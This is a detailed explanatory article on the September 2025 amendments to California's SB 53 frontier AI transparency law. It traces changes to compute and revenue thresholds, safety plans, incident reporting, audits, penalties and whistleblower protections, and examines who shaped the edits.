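# The September 2025 amendments to California's SB 53

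## What was SB 53, and what did it require in July 2025?

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law about the risk of the most powerful AI systems causing a disaster. The largest companies that build such systems must publish their plans for managing that risk. Developers must report serious incidents to the state and may not punish certain employees who raise concerns. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Its terms had changed a good deal since July, when some of its requirements were still new.

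### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

Wiener's earlier attempt was SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a 16 July 2025 hearing, SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before they began training a model, keep the ability to shut it down, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen them. If a model did harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offense. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system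 was being used in a high-risk setting. He still wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted," but he wanted better evidence behind them.

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group took public comment on a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on 17 June, endorsing no particular bill. Its members argued that companies should disclose how they assess and reduce risk, that outsiders should check those assessments, and that developers should have to report incidents to government while users could do so voluntarily. They also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangers even when no law has been broken. They were more guarded about whom to regulate, suggesting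 that the amount of computing used to train a model might serve best as "an initial filter" before closer scrutiny. They urged lawmakers to consider marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what people could already do with, for example, a search engine.

At the start of July 2025, SB 53 was about half a year old and had two subjects, a public computing cluster and protection for whistleblowers, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) had described in April. The Senate passed that version 37–0 on 28 May, according to *CA SB53* (2025), a page in LegiScan's legislative database. The Working Group's report followed, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says it "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener. On 8 July he added requirements for published safety plans, transparency reports and incident reporting. Encode AI (2025), an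 advocacy group and one of the bill's three co-sponsors, described the additions as writing the Working Group's recommendations into law. Senators first voted on these requirements in September, so their unanimous vote in May does not show what they thought of them.

### Compute, foundation models and safety plans

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetical operations, which gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of those operations. The threshold in SB 53 is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, although the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection at one point mistakenly wrote "per second". A machine that performed a billion billion operations every second would need a little over three years to reach the threshold. The European Union's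 AI Act has a default threshold a tenth as high, 10^25. Wiener said the companies above SB 53's threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models.

The bill defines a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind general chatbots fit this definition, but a program trained only on what viewers have watched to recommend television shows does not. People in the field usually use "frontier model" for the most advanced foundation models of the day. The committee's staff gave OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. The July text did not define a frontier model, and a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained about the omission.

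Developers had already begun to publish two kinds of documents about these models, though no law required it. A safety plan covers a company's models generally and describes which dangers the company tests for, which results would worry it, and what it would do then. A model card, which OpenAI calls a "system card", comes out with a particular model and reports its test results. Google's safety plan, for example, set a "critical capability level" for models that could significantly assist high-impact cyberattacks, with an early-warning mark below it. Its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Working Group quoted, disclosed that the model had passed the early-warning mark. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But developers decided how much to include. The committee's staff observed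 that the cards differ widely in depth, and that these differences can make some models look safer than others when they are not.

### The July text in outline

SB 53 made both documents legally mandatory but let developers choose their own precautions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, explained in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that companies would define their own protocols and publish them, "and then they will have to follow them."

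The committee approved the bill on 16 July with a set of amendments, and LegiScan dates the amended bill to 17 July. In outline, and going by the amendments as the committee's staff printed them, the July text came to this:

- It applied to large developers. These were developers that had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations and had taken in over $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The Attorney General could update the definition by regulation.
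- A large developer had to write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol, its plan for managing catastrophic risk. That meant, roughly, the risk that a model would contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage.
- Whenever it deployed a new or substantially modified model that its protocol covered, it had to publish a transparency report with the results of its risk assessments and its reasons for going ahead.
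- It had to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the Attorney General within 15 days.
- From 2030 it had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it had kept to its protocol.
- It could not silence or punish employees who reported a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. "Employees" here included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk.
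- Penalties came in three tiers, from at most $10,000 for an unknowing breach that endangered nobody to at most $10 million for a repeated, knowing breach that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.
- A state consortium would draw up plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

Unlike the other items in that list, CalCompute places no duty on AI companies. Wiener had also included it in SB 1047. According to the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the reasoning is that universities would normally study whether a new technology is safe but cannot afford computing on the scale that large developers use. A public cluster would narrow that gap.

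SB 53 sets up a consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency to plan, but not build, a cloud computing cluster. Its 14 unpaid members must work out what the cluster would cost, who should run it and who should get to use it. The agency's secretary appoints eight of them, four from universities and national laboratories and four technical experts. The Speaker of the Assembly picks three from labor organizations, and the Senate Rules Committee picks three from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates. The consortium must report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, after which it dissolves. The plan must include a fully owned and hosted cloud platform, with staff to run it and help people use it. The cluster would preferably be set up within the University of California, which could then accept private donations for it.

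The CalCompute provisions take effect only if the Legislature appropriates funds. The enacted text, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB53*, also contains this condition. Senator Scott Wiener therefore slightly overstated the bill's effect when he announced in September that it advanced an industrial policy for AI by "creating" CalCompute.

### What the committee added on 16 July

Several items in that outline were new. On 8 July the bill had no revenue test and no audits, and it had blanks where the penalty amounts should have been. Wiener agreed to the committee's amendments, which changed these points among others:

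| | 8 July version | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for coverage | None | Over $100 million a year |
| Independent audits | None | At least yearly from 2030 |
| Maximum penalties | Blank | $10,000 to $10 million, by tier |
| Deaths or serious injuries in "catastrophic risk" | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Capability thresholds | No mention | Developer states them in its protocol and discloses when a model reaches one |
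| Ability to shut a model down | No mention | Developer discloses whether it can |
| Reasons for deploying a model | Only if deployment would pose a catastrophic risk | For every model under the protocol |
| Incidents that threaten life | 15 days, like any other | Also within 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Attorney General's yearly summary of reports | None | From 2027 |

The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drew their reasons mostly from the Working Group. They also looked at New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which had passed both houses and was awaiting the governor's decision. By their account, the New York bill required independent audits, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. They called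 the audits arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. Without outside checks, they argued, SB 53 would be like letting students grade their own exams. But people who commented on the Working Group's draft had warned that AI auditing was immature and had no settled standards. The 2030 start date was meant to address this by giving the AI auditing market time to grow.

They returned to the Google and OpenAI cards for capability thresholds. If a company has to state which test result would worry it, outside experts can run the same test and check whether its report was accurate. The shutdown requirement was milder than it may look in the table. SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, while SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they had that ability, and only for models under their own control.

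Most of the package made the bill stricter, but some changes loosened it. The revenue test exempted smaller companies however much computing they used, which the staff intended in order to spare startups. They took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had published on 7 July. The same amendments appear, from the renumbering, to have deleted a legislative finding that the 10^26 threshold by itself covered only highly resourced developers. Developers also got 30 days to correct a first minor violation before facing any penalty. The amended text lowered the casualty figure from 100 to 50, a change the staff's explanation does not mention.

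LegiScan records the committee's vote as 9–0 in the bill's history and 10–0 in the roll call. The Chamber of Progress (a technology industry association) and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The California Chamber coalition's letter addressed the 8 July version, which did not require audits or specify penalty amounts. The letter is therefore good evidence of what the coalition disliked in Wiener's own draft, but much weaker evidence of its views on anything the committee added later.

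### Why the starting point matters

The September amendments look different depending on which of the two July versions they are compared with. Neither the 8 July version nor the final text includes audits, so comparing those two does not show that audits were ever removed. The penalties also seem to get stronger, because a blank amount becomes a maximum of $1 million. Starting from the other July version, the negotiators deleted the audits and, according to the California Assembly staff's September list of changes, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Similarly, the revenue test looks like a new exemption when compared with the 8 July version, but in the other version it already existed, and its threshold rose fivefold, to $500 million, for the heaviest duties.

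The July text is the better baseline because it was the text of the bill for about seven weeks, from 17 July until the amendments of early September. Wiener agreed to it, and no one voted against it in the Assembly committee that wrote it. But seven weeks is a short time, and neither house held a floor vote on that version. The September amendments removed the audits and the $10 million ceiling, which the committee had recently added and Wiener had not included in his 8 July version. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, which was already in the version Wiener brought to the committee.

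## How were the final amendments made, and by whom?

The Assembly amended the July text twice. The first amendments came out of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 29 August and raised the revenue threshold fivefold. The second, made on the Assembly floor on 5 September, rewrote much of the bill, and both houses then passed that version unchanged. The official record gives a date and vote count for each stage but much less information about who wanted which changes. Governor Newsom's administration helped negotiate the September amendments, but the public evidence does not show which edits it asked for.

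### The suspense file and the August amendment

After the privacy committee approved SB 53 in July, the bill went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which looks at what bills would cost the state. According to LegiScan, the committee placed it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills with significant costs, on 20 August. The San Francisco Public Press, which looked into how SB 53 changed, described the suspense file as a twice-yearly ritual in which the committee decides in secret which bills go to the full Assembly and which stay on the list indefinitely. The committee had received about 260 other bills along with SB 53.

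The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a floor analysis, which staff write to brief members before a vote, gave cost estimates for SB 53. The Department of Justice expected to need about $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, mostly for eight new positions, and said it could not absorb the expense. The Government Operations Agency estimated that planning CalCompute would cost $2.5 million.

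On 29 August the committee voted 11–1 to recommend that the Assembly pass the bill with amendments. These entered the bill's text on Tuesday 2 September at its second reading, a formal stage that adds committee amendments before the debate. By Friday, floor amendments had replaced this version. It is easy to overlook because the lists of changes that staff published later in September compare the July text directly with the final one.

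The revenue threshold is the only change that clearly belongs to this version. In July, California Assembly staff wrote that the privacy committee's amendments had added a threshold of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups." FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), dates the floor analysis to 3 September. That analysis repeats the July sentence almost word for word but gives the threshold as $500 million. Staff evidently changed the figure on purpose, but they did not explain why sparing startups now required a threshold five times as high.

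### What changed on 5 September

On 3 September, SB 53 reached third reading, the stage when members debate a bill and vote on it. Two days later the Assembly suspended Rule 69(b)(1), part of its rule on floor amendments, and amended the bill again. Unlike a committee amendment, a floor amendment does not need a hearing first.

Staff wrote the 8 September floor analysis, California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), largely by editing the earlier one. Comparing the two shows most of what changed. The table also draws on the July text and, for its last column, the privacy committee staff's later summary of the bill.

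| Provision | July text | 2 September text | 5 September text (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the heaviest duties | $100 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Developers above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold | No transparency report | No transparency report | A shorter transparency report |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services (OES) |
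| Who can update the definition of a covered developer | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Contractors' whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Disclosing whether a model can be shut down | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Deaths or serious injuries in "catastrophic risk" | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
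| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | Unclear | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | Unclear | $1 million |

The two "unclear" cells come from weaknesses in the 3 September analysis, which did not mention audits and described the penalty as "unspecified" although the July text had set amounts. The August amendment may have deleted the audits and blanked out the penalties, or staff may have reused wording from a summary of the 8 July version, which lacked both. Staff did reuse some old material. The analysis's opening summary includes a duty on operators of computing clusters to collect information about customers, which is missing from its list of the bill's provisions and looks like a leftover from SB 1047. The audits and the $10 million ceiling therefore disappeared between 17 July and 5 September, but the evidence does not establish a more precise date. At the 11 September hearing,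 Wiener listed the $1 million penalty among the recent amendments, which suggests that the change was made on 5 September.

The only source for the date of another change is a press report. The San Francisco Public Press reported that until 5 September developers would have had to report the theft of a model's weights if it could lead to safety risks, and afterwards only if someone died or was injured. That may well be right, but the same article wrongly says that the number of deaths in the definition of catastrophic risk was 100 until 5 September. It had been 50 since July, and the 3 September analysis also used that figure.

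Staff also changed their description of the bill, from "a light-touch approach" on 3 September to "an extremely light-touch approach" on 8 September.

### Back to committee

The floor amendments were so extensive that SB 53 could not go straight to a vote. Assembly Rule 77.2 allows the Speaker to send a bill back to a committee in these circumstances, and SB 53 returned to the privacy committee on 8 September. The committee's chair, Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that the bill was back because it had changed substantially on the floor after her committee heard it in July, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

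On 9 September the Assembly suspended Joint Rule 62(a), which deals with advance notice of committee hearings. This allowed a hearing on SB 53 on Thursday 11 September, three days after the referral. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2025), the official record for 12 September, shows the Assembly using the same kind of waiver to let two committees hear other bills that afternoon or evening, whenever the chair called them.

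At the hearing, the committee could approve or reject the new text but had little chance to improve it. Under a 2016 ballot measure, California's constitution requires a bill's final wording to be public for 72 hours before the last vote. Another amendment would have restarted the 72 hours, and the session was due to end the following night. There was also little time to study the text. In the September committee analysis, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions because the amendments "went into print late last week."

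### The hearing of 11 September

Wiener spoke first and described the amendments. He said that, apart from the whistleblower protections, the bill now covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies below the revenue threshold would make basic safety disclosures, and the disclosures for larger companies had been simplified. The Attorney General would no longer issue regulations. Developers would have to review their safety frameworks every year, and would give OES confidential assessments of the risks from models they used only internally, instead of publishing them. Wiener said, "We establish a penalty of $1 million per violation," but did not mention that the July text had allowed $10 million.

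He did not mention the end of the audits or the loss of protection for contractors, and neither did anyone else at the hearing. Bauer-Kahan's own committee had added the audits eight weeks earlier. In her closing remarks she praised the whistleblower protections, which she believed had been in the bill from the beginning, but did not mention whom they now excluded. The cuts were not concealed, because the September committee analysis lists 13 ways in which the bill had become narrower, starting with the audits and including the loss of protection for contractors. But the cuts would have seemed milder to someone who only listened to the hearing than to someone who read the analysis.

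The bill's second witness, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of its sponsors, spoke only about CalCompute. She told members that this part of the bill had not changed since their last vote.

The opponents were brief and friendly. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Wiener for his work since July, said her organization still opposed the bill unless he amended it further, and referred members to its letter. The Chamber of Progress and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, endorsed her comments. A lobbyist for Anthropic said the company supported the bill.

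Most of the questions came from Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair. She asked how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. Wiener answered that safety and innovation were compatible, and that a disaster without any rules in place could provoke a much harsher reaction. Dixon then pointed out that malicious actors might have less than $500 million in revenue and so go unnoticed. Wiener replied that he did not want to put the same obligations on startups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that smaller developers would still have some duties. The August amendment had enlarged the group Dixon was worried about by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but she did not ask the reason for the increase, and Wiener did not offer one.

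She also asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he could not speak for them. Another member, Joe Patterson, asked about developers outside California, and Wiener said the law would apply to any company doing business in the state.

The committee approved the bill 12–1.

### The last two votes

On Friday 12 September the Assembly gave the amended bill its second reading and, late that evening, its third. The Assembly normally takes up bills in the order of its Daily File, the printed agenda. Suspending Rule 63 allowed members to consider SB 53 outside that order ("without reference to file"). Going by the surrounding entries in the Assembly's journal, they voted between 10:11 p.m. and midnight.

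The official journal and LegiScan both record the result as 59–7, with 14 members not voting. Dixon voted for the bill. The San Francisco Public Press reports the vote as 57–7 and wrongly describes Dixon, an Assembly member, as a state senator. Its count may have been an early one. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in its briefing for senators that night, gave the vote as 45–7 and noted that the roll call was not yet available, so the ayes seem to have gone up as more members recorded their votes.

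SB 53 had started in the Senate, so senators had to decide whether to accept the Assembly's amendments. This step is called concurrence, and it is a yes-or-no vote on the whole amended bill. They concurred 29–8 on 13 September. They must have done so soon after midnight, because Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025), which reports the approval, went online at 1:31 a.m. Sacramento time. (That article also says the bill protects contractors who blow the whistle. This was true of the July text but not of the one the Senate had just approved.)

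In the California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File #3* (2025), the agenda that listed the bill, the Legislature's lawyers summarized the Assembly's amendments and marked them as substantial. But, as is usual for a concurrence vote, they compared the final text with the much shorter bill the Senate had passed in May, so their summary lists only additions and does not mention the audits.

The staff briefing gave senators who relied on it two incompatible accounts of the bill. It correctly described the new role of OES, but it also reproduced an old statement from Wiener's office saying that incidents would be reported to the Attorney General, who could adjust the bill's scope.

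### Who shaped the edits

The best evidence about the governor's role comes from two supporters of the bill who spoke publicly while it was pending. Wiener told the committee on 11 September that after the July hearing he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" and had then taken the floor amendments. Adam Billen of Encode AI, a co-sponsor, said the final round came from negotiations with the governor's administration and with stakeholders. Both had an interest in suggesting that Newsom supported the bill. Still, they were in a position to know, and they spoke in front of trade groups that had been following the bill closely. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later gave the San Francisco Public Press a longer list of participants that included the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

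The participants have given few other details. In an interview on 17 September, less than a week after the Assembly vote, Wiener said he could not recall many of them because of the rush at the end of the session. When the Public Press asked his staff why particular amendments had been made and who had been involved in individual line edits, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." When announcing the signing, the California Governor's Office (2025) called the bill "responsive to the recommendations" of the Working Group. This shows that Newsom was content with the result, but it does not identify anything he asked for.

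We can guess at some of the governor's requests. The September amendments moved incident reports from the Attorney General, who is elected separately, to OES, which answers to the governor. They also gave the Department of Technology, another of the governor's agencies, the job of advising on the bill's scope. A governor's staff would naturally want a say in new work for their own agencies, and might have proposed these changes. Cost does not look like the explanation. The California Legislature's floor analysis of 11 September estimated that OES might need a few million dollars a year, roughly what the Department of Justice had expected to spend under the earlier text. But other people could have wanted the same changes for their own reasons. Companies may have preferred not to send sensitive reports to the official who could sue them, or not to let that official decide whom the law covered.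 The edit alone doesn't show which of these happened.

Newsom could also influence the bill without his staff drafting anything. He had vetoed Wiener's previous bill a year earlier, so Wiener had good reason to settle objections before the Legislature voted. Companies also understood that the decision was Newsom's, and OpenAI made its request about the bill in a letter to him. It is therefore plausible that the administration had considerable weight in the talks, but this does not show which edits Newsom's staff wanted for their own reasons and which they passed along for somebody else.

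For industry as a whole, there is better evidence of why the amendments were made than of who wrote them. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", and listed all 13 changes under that heading. Billen described the amendments more favorably, saying they dealt with good-faith concerns about large developers, added transparency duties for smaller ones, and brought the bill closer to the Working Group report. The two accounts conflict less than they may seem to, because the staff were listing ways the bill had narrowed, and the duties for smaller developers were an addition.

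The opponents' joint letter, which staff excerpted in the California Legislature's last floor analysis, is evidence that talks had been going on for a while. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for improvements "over the last several weeks", when the floor amendments were only a few days old.

Mebust named only two industry participants, saying that Anthropic provided technical assistance and that Wiener held discussions with TechNet. "Technical assistance" could mean anything from pointing out an unworkable definition to supplying replacement language. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and its letter of support commended both Wiener and Newsom "for their leadership", but this courtesy is weak evidence about who negotiated what. TechNet kept its position of opposing the bill unless amended, so whatever Wiener offered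 did not satisfy it.

The August amendment is the hardest to attribute. It raised the revenue threshold for the bill's heaviest duties fivefold, and its author is unknown, although its date is known fairly exactly. The Appropriations Committee made its decision in private, and Wiener and Billen were both talking about the floor amendments when they mentioned the administration. Mebust's list might also cover the August change, because the Public Press reported it right after describing both rounds, but the article does not make this clear.

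## Which companies and models does the final text cover?

The final text covers any company, regardless of size, that has trained or begun to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. The July text placed duties only on large developers. The amendments therefore relieved some companies of most of their duties and gave others duties for the first time. They also reduced the number of models each company has to account for.

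### One group of companies becomes two

Under the July text, a company was a large developer only if it met both the compute test and the $100 million revenue test. Under the final text, a company that meets the compute test is a frontier developer. If it also had over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, it is a large frontier developer.

The two texts also count revenue differently. The July definition, as the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed it, used the revenue of "the person" that trained the model. The final text adds the revenue of the company's affiliates, meaning anyone who controls it, anyone it controls, and anyone under the same control. Suppose a laboratory earns $60 million a year and belongs to a company that earns $2 billion. On a plain reading of the July text, the laboratory had no duties, but under the final text it has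 all of them. The change also stops a large company from avoiding the heavier duties by training its models in a low-revenue subsidiary. An outside investor's revenue does not count unless the investor controls the developer.

The table shows which duties fall on which companies.

| Duty | July text: large developer | Final text: every frontier developer | Final text: large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
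| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with a new model | Yes, with risk results | Yes, basic facts only | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose assessments of risk from internal use | Yes, publicly | No | Yes, as confidential summaries to OES |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
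| Make no such statements about following its own plan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Not silence or punish protected whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor from 2030 | Yes | No | No |

In September, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the two tiers put the stricter transparency duties on companies with more resources while keeping a minimum for everyone else. But the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for protected whistleblowing.

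### From foundation models to frontier models

The July text applied to a large developer's foundation models generally, including those trained with far less than 10^26 operations. The company could leave a model out of its safety and security protocol, but it had to publish how it made these exclusions and which models remained. The 8 July version let a company exclude models that "do not pose" material catastrophic risks. The privacy committee's amendments narrowed this to models incapable of posing such risks. Transparency reports were due only for models under the protocol, but the duty to report incidents applied to all of a large developer's foundation models.

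The final text limits nearly all of these duties to frontier models. For example, if someone steals the weights of a smaller model, the developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report the theft, whatever its consequences.

The final text is slightly stricter than the July text in one respect, because it requires a large frontier developer's framework to apply to all its frontier models, with no exemption for those the company considers harmless. The July text would have let a company exempt even a model above 10^26 operations if the company could justify calling the model incapable of posing a catastrophic risk.

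The amendments limited the bill to frontier models, even though Newsom had objected to covering only the largest models when he vetoed SB 1047. At the 11 September hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, Wiener told the committee that the new limit was "consistent with what we did with SB 1047." The governor's office could still have been the source of the change, since a light transparency law might have worried Newsom less than SB 1047 did, but nothing in his public statements suggests he wanted it.

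Wiener also pointed out an exception for whistleblowers. A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger from any foundation model, including one below the compute threshold. He said the protections would therefore "apply more broadly," but they are broader only in which models employees can report on. The employer must still be a frontier developer, so the protections do not cover employees of companies that have only trained smaller models.

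### Counting fine-tuning

Developers usually train a model further after the first run, for example by fine-tuning it on a smaller, more specific set of data or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Both texts add this later computing to the total. A company that uses 8×10^25 operations on the first run and 3×10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1×10^26 and passes the threshold, although neither stage would pass it alone.

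The texts differ when one company builds on another's model. The July text counted the original training run and any later modifications "to a preceding foundation model", without specifying whose work counted. If a developer had published the weights of a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, and a company with $150 million in revenue had fine-tuned it with another 10^24, a regulator could have argued that the second company had a model trained with 2.01×10^26 operations and was a large developer.

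The final text makes that argument much harder. It counts later modifications that "the developer applies", and it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". The second company has used only 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, so it is probably not a frontier developer. Some doubt remains because the rule for adding up compute still includes "the original training run" without specifying who must have carried it out. But the new wording should reassure startups that adapt other companies' models.

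### Four companies compared

Four imaginary companies show how these rules work together. None of them has affiliates.

| Company | Revenue in the preceding year | Most heavily trained model | Duties under the July text | Duties under the final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | 2×10^26 operations | None | Those of every frontier developer |
| B | $300 million | 2×10^26 operations | All | Those of every frontier developer |
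| C | $2 billion | 2×10^26 operations | All, for its foundation models generally | Those of a large frontier developer, mostly for frontier models only |
| D | $2 billion | 5×10^25 operations | None | None |

The amendments narrowed the bill in some ways, but they also gave Company A duties it did not have under the July version. When it releases its model, it must publish a short report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to OES, avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and tell its covered employees about their right to report dangers.

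Company B's duties were cut the most. Under the July text, it would have had to publish and follow a safety plan, disclose the results of its risk assessments, explain why it was releasing its model, and hire an auditor from 2030. The final text requires none of this. The August amendment, made when the bill still had only one group of companies, had removed all of Company B's duties, and the floor amendments of 5 September restored a few. The floor amendments therefore widened the range of companies covered, after the August amendment had narrowed it.

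It is hard to tell how much the loss of companies like B matters. According to Wiener, training the most advanced models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company with $300 million in revenue would need to spend about a year's revenue on one model or raise the money from investors. There may be few such companies at any one time, and a successful one could soon outgrow the category. But if the cost of 10^26 operations keeps falling, more companies with modest revenue will be able to afford them.

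Company C has the heaviest duties under both texts, but those duties cover fewer of its models under the final one. Suppose it releases a second model trained with 5×10^25 operations. The July text would have required the company to include this model in its protocol or explain why the model could not pose a catastrophic risk, but the final text lets it leave the model out without explanation.

Neither text covers Company D, even though its model exceeds the European Union's default threshold five times over. D's model and C's second model used the same amount of computing, but under the July text, oddly, only C had duties concerning its model, because C had also trained a larger one. The final text covers neither model, which is more consistent and lets a company apply the rule without judging whether a smaller model might be dangerous. However, the public learns less about models just below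 the threshold.

Companies have to work out for themselves whether and how SB 53 applies to them, because the law does not name them, require them to register, or ask any agency to publish a list. In a 2025 client alert, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the law firm Latham & Watkins advised developers approaching the thresholds to start preparing well in advance, because the duties begin once a company crosses them.

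### Does a revenue test make sense?

The committee's staff presented the revenue test in July as a response to the Working Group's doubts about relying on compute alone, but the connection is weak. The Working Group had suggested compute as a first filter before closer scrutiny, which a revenue test doesn't provide. Revenue measures what a company can afford, and that may have little to do with its model's capabilities.

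The Working Group also endorsed the view that "a single threshold metric is inadequate" because AI systems pose different kinds of risk. SB 53 uses two metrics, but neither measures a model's abilities. The Working Group pointed to the EU's AI Act as a more flexible approach. The Act also uses a compute threshold by default, but regulators can consider other evidence, such as a model's performance on capability tests or its number of business users. A scientific panel can also alert them to a risky model below the threshold.

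Revenue is a particularly weak guide to risk in AI because a company can pay for a huge training run with investors' money before it has sold much. Company A and Company C could have trained equally dangerous models. Dixon raised a similar worry at the hearing, and industry groups objected to size thresholds for their own reasons.

The case for a revenue test is mostly about fairness and cost. Writing a safety plan, keeping it up to date and documenting risk assessments takes staff, and a company with $60 million in revenue has fewer to spare than one with $2 billion. The test is also predictable, since a company knows its previous year's revenue when the new year begins. These are good reasons to give small companies fewer duties, but not to exempt them entirely, as the July text did. Under that text, a company with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations went from no duties to all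 of them when its revenue passed $100 million. The final text makes that step smaller, so putting the revenue line in the wrong place does less harm, but it also sets the line much higher, at a figure that is still unexplained.

### Who can move the thresholds?

Any fixed computing threshold will become outdated. The September committee analysis cited a projection that some models would use roughly 100 times as much computing for training by 2026 as models did in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. If training runs keep growing like this, the threshold of 10^26 operations will cover more and more companies, including some well behind the leaders. Developers are also learning to train models more efficiently. The committee's staff noted that a model capable of catastrophic harm may therefore need less computing in future, which could put it below the threshold.

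The July text let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer through regulation, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, to keep up with technology, research and international standards. MultiState, commenting on the early July version, said this would give the office "a ton of power over AI model developers." But a new definition could cover only well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that less well-resourced or less advanced developers were creating substantial catastrophic risk, the office had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly but could not extend the act to them itself. The July text therefore barred the Attorney General from adding a company like A if it counted as less well-resourced, but the final text covered such companies outright.

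The floor amendments of 5 September took this power away from the Attorney General. The Department of Technology must instead review the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send its recommendations to the Legislature. It must weigh almost the same factors as the Attorney General would have, including whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify this. The amendments also add a requirement that the department follow a definition in federal law or regulation as far as that is consistent with the purposes of the act.

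The department's job is broader in some ways. It must carry out a review every year, whereas the Attorney General was free to do nothing. The committee's staff expected that the department could recommend criteria based on what models can do, as well as on compute and revenue, though it cannot put its recommendations into effect. Latham & Watkins told clients that the act has a built-in mechanism for revising its key definitions, but that mechanism only requires regular proposals for revisions.

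The final text also drops the duty to warn the Legislature promptly about dangerous developers outside the act's scope. Lawmakers kept a finding that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. The department could raise such a danger in its yearly report, but the act does not specifically require it to look for one.

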